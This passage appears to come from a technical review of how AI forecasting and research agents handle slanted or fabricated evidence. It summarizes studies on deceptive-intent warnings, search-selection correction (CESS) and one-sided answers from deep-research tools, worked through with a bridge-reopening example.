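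The monitor is better suited to claims about the present and the past than to claims about the future. No report can establish when the bridge will open, but a forecaster can check whether any report directly supports the claim that the inspector found a serious fault. If none does, the forecaster can give that claim a probability below 1 and account for that uncertainty in the forecast.

Even then, a claim can follow from several reports together. Hu and colleagues give the example of a plane's rapid descent, which a reader can work out from two altitude readings taken at different times but not from either one alone. Their monitor labels each post separately, so it would miss this kind of inference. They suggest a version that identifies each premise a conclusion needs, links it to a source and checks the steps between them. The resulting record would also show which connections came from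 the reports and which an earlier model had inferred, so a later model could tell them apart.

### Inferring the author's intent

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Deceptive Intent Shielding, a method that adds a warning about what a piece of evidence seems designed to do. An analyst model reads the evidence and describes any deceptive purpose, such as selective citation or misleading framing. A second model then reads this description, followed by the evidence, before judging the claim.

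Wan and colleagues tested the method on false claims with fabricated evidence. One model had written the evidence and repeatedly revised it to make it more credible. Models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The table gives average ratings for the claims that were hardest to identify as false.

| Model judging the claim | No evidence | Fabricated evidence | With warnings from GPT-4.1 | With warnings from GPT-5 | With warnings from Qwen2.5 72B |
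|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

The warnings lowered belief in every case but never returned it to the level without evidence. GPT-4.1, which had also written the fabricated evidence, gave the most effective warnings. When GPT-5 was the judge, GPT-4.1's warnings removed 56% of the evidence's effect, compared with 27% for GPT-5's own warnings and 20% for Qwen's. A defender who doesn't know which model or person wrote the evidence should expect a reduction closer to 20% or 27%.

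These experiments included only false claims, so a warning that made models doubt everything would have done just as well. A fair test would also need true claims with honest evidence. To check that intent was detectable, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the evidence as supporting the claim directly, supporting it indirectly or opposing it. GPT-5 classified it as supporting the claim in about 99% of cases. But honest evidence for a true claim also supports it, so this result shows only that a model can identify whether evidence supports or opposes a claim.

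Intent is also an unreliable sign of slant. If an investor promoted a fair reporter's story, an analyst model would correctly find no intent to deceive in the story, but the promotion could still slant the evidence. The contractor's bulletin may be self-serving and still report useful facts.

Information about the source can help if the forecaster uses it to work out what may be missing. For example, a forecaster who knows that the contractor wrote a bulletin has a reason to search for inspection results. A general warning that the bulletin may be misleading is much less useful.

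### Correcting for what the search chose

A different approach is to estimate what the whole pool of documents supports from the part that a search found. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS) for AI agents that search, read and write reports. Each document has a score from −1 to 1 for which side it supports and how strongly, and CESS estimates the average score of the whole pool.

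It does this by giving more weight to documents that the search was unlikely to choose. Suppose the three encouraging Eastmere reports score +1 and the three discouraging ones −1, so the pool averages 0. An agent opens one report per search, with a probability of 0.3 for each encouraging report and 1/30 for each discouraging one. Over many searches, the reports it opens average +0.8.

The correction divides each score by the number of reports times the probability of choosing that report. An encouraging report then counts as 1/(6 × 0.3) = 0.56, and a discouraging one as −1/(6 × 1/30) = −5. The agent opens an encouraging report 90% of the time and a discouraging one 10% of the time, so the average over many searches is

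0.9 × 0.56 − 0.1 × 5 ≈ 0,

which is the true average of the pool.

One search is still a poor guide, because it gives either 0.56 or −5, and −5 is not even a possible average. CESS reduces this problem by first predicting every document's score, including those the agent never opens, from information available before the search. It then uses the weights only to correct errors in the predictions:

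estimate = average prediction + (actual score − predicted score) / (*N* × *p* × *s*).

*N* is the number of documents, *p* is the probability of choosing the document, and *s* is the probability that the search reaches that step. If the agent opens several documents, CESS averages the corrections over the maximum number of search rounds. It then keeps only about half of the total correction and limits the estimate to between −1 and 1. This adds some bias but makes the estimate much less erratic.

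The main test used 200 medical questions with 3,169 studies. A second test used a public research agent on 36 debate tasks and counted only the first two documents the agent chose. The researchers ranked either the supporting or the opposing documents first. The table shows the average error and how far the estimate changed between the two rankings.

| Method | Medical: error | Medical: change with ranking | Debate: error | Debate: change with ranking |
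|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions only | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

CESS had the lowest error in both tests. On the debate tasks, nearly all of the improvement came from predicting the scores of unread documents, and the weights added little. On the medical questions, CESS reduced the error by only 9%. The correction was more useful for reducing the effect of ranking on the results, which matters if someone has promoted favorable articles to the top.

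Ranking can also affect what an agent searches for next. In the debate test, each pair of searches started with the same query but used opposite rankings. By the fourth round, the two searches used different queries in 64% of the pairs and had chosen different sequences of documents in 75%. A slanted article near the top of the first search could therefore influence the rest of the search, even if the agent later reads many other articles.

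A forecaster needs to know the average score of the reports, how many independent reports there are, and how strong each one is. In the ten-report example, the full pool averages −0.2 and supports a forecast of 10%. A hundred independent reports with the same average would include twenty more unfavorable than favorable ones, and the probability would be close to zero.

News searches rarely meet the conditions for the correction. The agent needs a list of all the documents and a record of how likely it was to choose each one, and every document must have some chance of being chosen. A commercial news service usually doesn't supply these probabilities, and a system that reads only the top fifteen results has no chance of reading the twentieth.

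If an agent can't reach a known share of the pool, CESS gives a range for the pool's average. Suppose the agent can reach only the three encouraging Eastmere reports. The other half of the pool could average anything from −1 to 1, so the whole pool could average anything from 0 to 1. That range includes the true value of 0, but it also includes 1, which would mean every report was encouraging. If the agent doesn't know what share it is missing, it can only try different assumptions about that share.

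### Searching for opposing evidence

A forecasting system can't learn what an unread report contains by weighting the ones it has read, so it also needs to look for evidence against its current answer. AI research tools have often presented only one side. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave public systems 168 debate questions in August 2025 and counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for the view in the question and one against it.

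| System | One-sided answers | Average number of sources listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 18.3 |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 57.2 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 13.5 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 33.2 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 3.6 |

Listing more sources did not reliably make answers more balanced. Gemini listed over four times as many sources as Perplexity but gave one-sided answers more often. An answer counted as balanced if it included even one opposing statement, a low standard given that GPT-5's deep research answers averaged 142 statements.

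Part of the one-sidedness came from the questions. One was why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, which invites reasons for one answer. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also found that when GPT-5 was given opposite versions of the same question, it gave one-sided answers that supported the view in each version. A forecasting question such as "Will the bridge reopen by 30 June?" is more neutral, but an agent that has tentatively decided on "yes" could start writing searches that assume the bridge will reopen. The study judged only the final answers, so some systems may have read opposing material and left it out. These products are more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

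In the ten-report example, even a partly successful search helps a lot. A model that has seen only the four favorable reports forecasts 56%. If it then finds three of the six unfavorable ones, the odds become

0.25 × 1.5⁴ ÷ 1.5³ = 0.375,

and the forecast falls to 27%. This removes 29 of the 46 percentage points of error and reverses the decision. The forecast is still well above the 10% that the full pool supports.

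A search for opposing evidence can also overcorrect. Suppose the model's first search found only two of the four favorable reports, and a determined search for bad news then found all six unfavorable ones. The forecast would be 5%, half of what it should be. To avoid this, a system can search equally hard for evidence of each outcome. For Eastmere, it could run as many queries for signs of delay as for signs of early completion, and read equally far down each list of results. It should not stop once it has the same number of articles for each side, because a difference in numbers may itself be informative. Timing also matters, since an agent's early findings influence its later queries. Xiao and colleagues mention a system called HypoSearch that explores alternative directions before committing to one.

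### When the comparison is slanted or the truth is one-sided

Most of these methods depend on a comparison pool, which can be slanted too. If Eastmere's contractor issues forty bulletins and local websites copy them, most of the coverage will mention the early deck. A detector that compares articles could flag the one honest report about the welds because it leaves out the deck. If no reporter asked about the welds, every article will omit them and the comparison will show nothing unusual.

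Choosing outlets with different views helps only if they have different information. The left-leaning and right-leaning articles in the cherry-picking study may have relied on the same official statement. Adding sources with the opposite slant does not always help either. In the Ukraine study, the Ukrainian sources barely changed the models' average bias and made some diplomatic forecasts worse.

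Evidence can also be one-sided because one outcome is much more likely. Suppose nine of the ten reports had been favorable and one unfavorable. The full pool would then support odds of 0.25 × 1.5⁸ ≈ 6.4, or a probability of 87%. A system that required equal numbers would show the model one report from each side, and the two would cancel out, leaving the forecast at 20%. If 87% is the right probability, the expected Brier score is about 0.12 for a forecast of 87% and 0.56 for a forecast of 20%. Forced balance is therefore worse here than having no information and always answering 50%, which would score 0.25.

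Searching for balance does the most harm when opposing material is easy to find but weak. A search will find someone who disagrees with almost any prediction. If the model gives a columnist's doubts the same weight as an inspector's report, its forecasts will move towards the middle or towards the less likely outcome. The model still has to weigh each report by its likelihood ratio and discount repeats.
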